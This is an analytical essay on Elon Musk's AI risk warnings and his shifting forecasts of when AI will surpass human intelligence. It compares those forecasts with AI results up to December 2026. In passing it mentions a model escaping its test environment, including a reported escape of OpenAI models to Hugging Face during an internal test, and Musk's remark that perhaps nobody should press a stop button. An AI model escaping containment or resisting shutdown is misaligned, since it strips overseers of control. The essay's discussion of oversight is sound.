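On the day Musk spoke at the summit, Kamala Harris challenged its emphasis in a speech at the US embassy in London. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence and called for global action on them. But she argued that other threats were already doing harm and "to many people, also feel existential", as ITV News reported. Her examples included an older patient who lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

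She was using "existential" in a different sense from Musk's. A person can lose everything without humanity being in danger, so her examples do not refute his ranking, but they do show who is harmed if governments focus only on the largest possible loss. Most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park, and many of them feared that policymakers were abandoning their causes.

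Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, made the case from experience in his Blavatnik School of Government commentary. He recalled that governments once warned, in good faith, of a "Cyber 9/11". The threat proved almost non-existent, and working on it left governments with less effort for the ordinary software flaws that allowed data theft and disruption on an industrial scale. He feared that they would repeat the mistake with AI. He also argued that AI safety is not a single problem, because job losses, disinformation and military AI each need their own remedy. He cited Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had given limited energy and water supplies as a reason to doubt the existential scenario.

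Wachter's point works better as an argument about the timing and scale of greater-than-human intelligence than about whether it is possible. Shortages could slow the construction of data centres and limit how many copies of a model can run. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so high intelligence does not inherently require much power. Martin's precedent deserves more weight because he saw the diversion of effort from the inside, though it is only one case. Before 2020, many governments neglected warnings about pandemics, which were also rare and hard to quantify. Martin conceded that even the wildest optimist would want some monitoring of existential risk, and that the disagreement was over how to divide finite effort.

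Despite their quarrel, the two camps may need each other. GZERO quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long warned about loss of control, as saying that people who share his fears "have to support those who are warning about immediate harms", because together they could get safety standards started. Some measures serve both causes. A rule that developers must test a model and answer for its failures would have helped Harris's patient, and would also help catch a model that breaks out of its test environment. But the two causes still compete for limited money and ministers' time.

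### Chimpanzees and rival laboratories

By July 2026 Musk had gone from doubting that people could control AI to expecting that they would not. When Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him in the *Elon Musk on AI* interview whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he called it unlikely and again gave a comparison with apes as the reason. The comparison is garbled in the English transcript, but in the clearer version published by the Chinese portal Sina, *马斯克预测5年内AI或超越人类* (2026), he says that if the gap in intelligence between AI and humans is much larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees being in charge.

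He was nevertheless much more cheerful than in 2023. Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. He replied only that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. He saw no way to stop AI, and thought that perhaps nobody should press a stop button if one existed, because the most likely outcome was abundance. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests". Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds and, according to Sina, he said yes. But AI would expose everyone to the risk, not only those who chose to take it.

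Three months later, according to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (*马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026), Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. In 2018 he had used chimpanzees and their "cages" as a warning. His optimism rests on an idea he had already put to Carlson, that an AI which wants to understand the universe would spare humans because they are an interesting part of it. But curiosity is weak protection. Scientists' interest in chimpanzees led them to experiment on the animals for decades, and the species is endangered despite its reserves.

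In July, Musk proposed that competitors review each other's models. The leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, and each would give its rivals a week or two to inspect a new model before release. He wanted Chinese laboratories to take part, and reviewers to report dangers to both the American and Chinese governments. Governments would act only if a company was not fixing a problem others had found, because he doubted that officials had the technical understanding to judge a release. In September he added that companies could open-source their testing tools and audit the logs to catch reviewers who tried to steal a rival's technology. He compared the scheme to Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios set up to keep government censors away, and said that nobody should grade their own homework. Sunak had used almost the same phrase to him at Lancaster House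 to argue that governments should do the testing.

In 2023 Musk wanted a neutral third party to watch the companies. Competitors are not neutral, but they have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. They also have a motive to exaggerate, or to go easy on one another if they all want to release quickly. Several large developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not exchange unreleased models through it, and Musk's own AI company had not joined when he made the proposal. A review in the last fortnight before release would also come too late to prevent an escape like the one at OpenAI, whose models reached Hugging Face during an internal test.

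## When AI would be smarter than the smartest human: the forecast and its record

Musk gave no date at Bletchley Park or Lancaster House, but he has named many before and since, and several have passed. Whether AI met those dates depends on whether "smarter than the smartest human" means beating the best person at one task, beating the best person in nearly every field, or outdoing all humans combined.

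### What would confirm the forecast

A match or a test can show whether a machine beats the best person at one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Musk cannot have meant beating people at a single task, because that had already happened when he said that people were facing something smarter than themselves "for the first time".

Musk more likely meant smarter in nearly every field. In July 2023 he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human, at anything", according to International Business Times. In April 2024 he used the Bletchley Park phrase to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*, a Reuters story published by KSL. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

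To confirm this version, someone would have to choose a list of fields in advance and set the same problems for the AI and a leading specialist in each. Judges would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the AI would have to win in almost every field. Being better overall than any one person would not be enough, because the AI could still lose to the specialist in each field. The organisers would also have to decide whether physical skills such as surgery count.

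Deciding what would show that AI is smarter than all humans combined is much harder. Musk himself called that level "a high bar" in 2023. In April 2024 he spoke of AI's total "sentient compute" exceeding that of humanity. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry's promises, replied in an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, that he did not really understand the prediction.

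If Musk meant computing power, the number of chips required can be estimated. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that 1,000 trillion operations a second would probably be enough to match one human brain, within a range from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion. One Nvidia H100, the chip that AI companies were competing to buy in 2024, performs roughly 1,000 trillion. Matching everyone alive would therefore take about 8 billion H100s, or anywhere from 80 million to 800 billion across Carlsmith's range. The chips would also need software that used their computing power as well as brains use theirs. A better test would be whether AI systems, working alone, made discoveries faster than all the world's researchers.

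### Five- to tenfold growth in what?

At Lancaster House, Musk based his forecast on past progress, which he put at a five- to tenfold increase in AI's capability each year. In Skeptic's transcript, he adds that it would "certainly" grow by an order of magnitude in 2024. Growth of five- to tenfold a year would make AI 25 to 100 times as capable two years after the talk, and 125 to 1,000 times as capable after three.

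Musk did not say what he was multiplying. It cannot have been test scores, because a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly reaches 100% once its score has grown two and a half times. Yet he treated the figure as a simple measure of quality, telling Sunak that a developer a year behind would be "five times worse".

When Musk made a similar claim in April 2024, he did say what he was measuring. Marcus quotes him as saying that the amount of computer hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. In the same interview, he said xAI had used about 20,000 H100s to train Grok 2 and would need 100,000 for Grok 3, a fivefold increase.

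Hardware can be counted, but capability does not rise in proportion to it. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting the next word is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the error by 100^−0.05, or about 0.79, which is a reduction of about a fifth. Small reductions in this error have often brought large gains in what models can do, so progress may still be fast, but nobody can work out how intelligent a model will be directly from a count of chips.

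Musk's figure is more accurate by a measure that researchers developed after he spoke. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In 2024 and early 2025 it doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold a year. By this measure, Musk's range was too high for the years he was extrapolating from but about right for the year he was predicting.

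Even a correct growth rate would not give a date, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to being smarter than the smartest human. Musk acknowledged to Sunak that new technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which rapid growth eventually levels off, but he believed that AI would stay on the steep part "for a long time". He could not have inferred this from past progress, since an S-curve and endless exponential growth look much the same at the start.

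### The dates he gave

*Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040. By July 2020 he was predicting a much earlier date. In a New York Times interview that The Irish Times republished, he said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that everything would not necessarily "go to hell" by then, only get "unstable or weird". *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reported his prediction as a forecast for 2025.

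Musk moved the date back in July 2023, on the day he launched xAI. In an audio conversation on Twitter, he told two members of the US Congress that digital superintelligence was "five or six years away", which means mid-2028 to mid-2029. TechCentral's report of the launch has the same estimate. He spoke at Bletchley Park less than four months later, so this estimate is the best guide to the date he had in mind there.

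Musk moved his forecast to an earlier date again the following spring. In March 2024 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would match any person by 2029, and Musk replied on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and than all humans combined by 2029. Fox 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* covers the exchange. In April he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", though in the same interview he said "within two years". He thought it would exceed all humans in five years.

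At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI could become smarter than any individual that year and smarter than all of humanity within five years, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him that month as "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. By July he was less definite, telling Beddoes that AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years and calling this a guess.

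Musk has since given two more forecasts of when AI will surpass individual humans. On 31 August he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, excluding work that involves "shaping atoms". The post appears in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). In September, replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, he wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or in 2028 at the latest.

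| When Musk spoke | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than all people combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | by July 2025 | no date |
| July 2023 | mid-2028 to mid-2029 | no date |
| March 2024 | 2025 | by 2029 |
| April 2024 | end of 2025, or by April 2026 | April 2029 |
| January 2026 | 2026 | by January 2031, or by 2030 |
| July 2026 | no date | about July 2031 |
| August 2026 | end of 2027, digital work only | no date |
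| September 2026 | end of 2027, or 2028 | no date |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's forecast date for AI surpassing all of humanity moved from April 2029 to July 2031. The date was five years away both times, so the forecast is little help in judging when to expect this.

Musk's date for AI surpassing any one person has moved less regularly. It slipped by 24 months in the nearly 29 months from April 2024 to the end of August 2026, and he narrowed the claim to digital work. But over the six years from 2020 to August 2026, it slipped by about two and a half years, so the wait he expected fell from five years to 16 months. This is why Mehta, who started from 2017, could write that Musk's timeline keeps shrinking, while Marcus, who started from 2024, accused him of quietly pushing it back.

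Musk missed the deadlines that have passed. His New York Times forecast came due in July 2025, the month he presented Grok 4. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, quotes him calling it the smartest AI in the world and better than "almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". Even this claim, made while promoting his own product, fell well short of "vastly smarter than humans". At Davos, he effectively conceded that he had missed the end-of-2025 deadline by again putting the event in the future.

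His forecasts for his other companies have also been too early. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, mentioned self-driving Teslas, a flight to Mars that Musk first promised for 2024, and a truck that arrived more than two years late. Morris also pointed out that xAI was trying to raise billions of dollars at the time, and predicting that AI will soon surpass everyone helps a company raise money to build it. All this is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, but less of a reason to dismiss his prediction that AI will surpass humans. In 2020, when OpenAI had just introduced GPT-3, he said that clever people underrated AI because they could not imagine a computer as smart as themselves, and he was right to take the prospect seriously.

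### Marcus's million dollars

The day after the Tangen interview, Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that no AI would be smarter than the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025. Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus (2022) had already challenged Musk over an earlier prediction of AGI by 2029, with a stake that grew from $100,000 to $500,000.

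Marcus explained the terms of the 2024 bet a few days later. He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He and Hankejh would therefore win by finding one piece of such work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He listed things he doubted AI would manage in time, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries. He accepted that AI might do some of them by the deadline, but not all.

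These terms heavily favoured Marcus, who admitted that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place. They were still a fair reading of Musk's own definition, "smarter than any human, at anything". Some of the examples were less fair. Riding a mountain bike through a forest and cleaning an unfamiliar house are not intellectual work, and a machine could fail at both because it lacked a good body.

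Musk never answered, and his representatives did not reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. In a prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers, 93% of participants expected him to decline. His silence proves little about what he believed, since a million dollars would make no difference to a man of his wealth and losing could embarrass him. He would have lost if he had accepted. When Musk made his new forecast in August 2026, Marcus offered to bet him another million, and Musk again did not respond.

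Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. They chose ten tasks for AI to perform by the end of 2027, leaving out any that depended on advances in hardware. Marcus writes in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that a task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has built the system. These terms are better than those he offered Musk because a single remaining human advantage does not decide the result.

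In September 2026, before the mathematical results of that autumn, Marcus judged that AI had managed "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. One task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and another is to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Although there is no Nobel prize for mathematics, "approximately zero" would be hard to defend today.

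### AI in December 2026

AI now beats the best people at some of the hardest intellectual tasks. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That problem, an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns whether certain formulas are too complex to compute with any efficient sequence of additions and multiplications.

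Chandra and colleagues found something similar in physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), they gave 50 unpublished research calculations to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. But the researchers had chosen well-defined problems, and much of a leading physicist's skill lies in deciding which problem to work on.

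AI does not yet beat the best person in nearly every field. Forecasting is a useful test because it draws on knowledge of many subjects and nobody can look up the answers. Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the spring 2026 round, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

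Software is a more surprising exception, given how good AI is at writing it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Some of that human involvement may be deciding what the company wants, which even a perfect programmer would have to ask. Still, the 88% figure is hard to reconcile with AI that surpasses the best engineers at their whole job.

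The gap is wider in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Real robots are further behind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was even close to 1% as productive as a person. Musk's August forecast excludes physical work, but his July 2023 definition, "at anything", includes it.

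There is no sign that AI is smarter than all humans combined. If it were, people would have little to add to its work, but Google DeepMind's engineers evidently still contribute. In the autumn's proofs, AI solved problems that had defeated every mathematician who tried them. That is as close as AI has come to this standard, but mathematics is unusually suitable because a computer can check a proof step by step, which is not possible for a business strategy or a novel.

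Musk's forecast for 2026 therefore has less than a month left and will almost certainly fail, unless he meant only individual tasks, in which case it was true before he made it. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and Musk welcomed the change. If the word applies to every chatbot, it no longer distinguishes AI that is smarter than humans, which could make the next failed forecast harder to see. In October Musk wrote on X that a super-persuasive superintelligence would overcome many people, perhaps including him, but he did not say when.

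At a technology conference in Dubai in December 2026, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems are unreliable and lack deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). This contradicts Musk's forecast for digital work, so the end of 2027 will test both predictions. Reliability is the stronger of Marcus's two objections, because an expert who sometimes invents facts is not the best in the field. But he has fewer examples of what AI can't do than he had in 2024, when he could name scientific discovery as beyond its immediate reach.

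In July 2023, just before Bletchley Park, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by mid-2028 or mid-2029. He then abandoned that forecast, but it is the most plausible of his dates. AI caught up quickly in forecasting and mathematics, so the forecast now looks possible for intellectual work, though not for everything people do with their hands.
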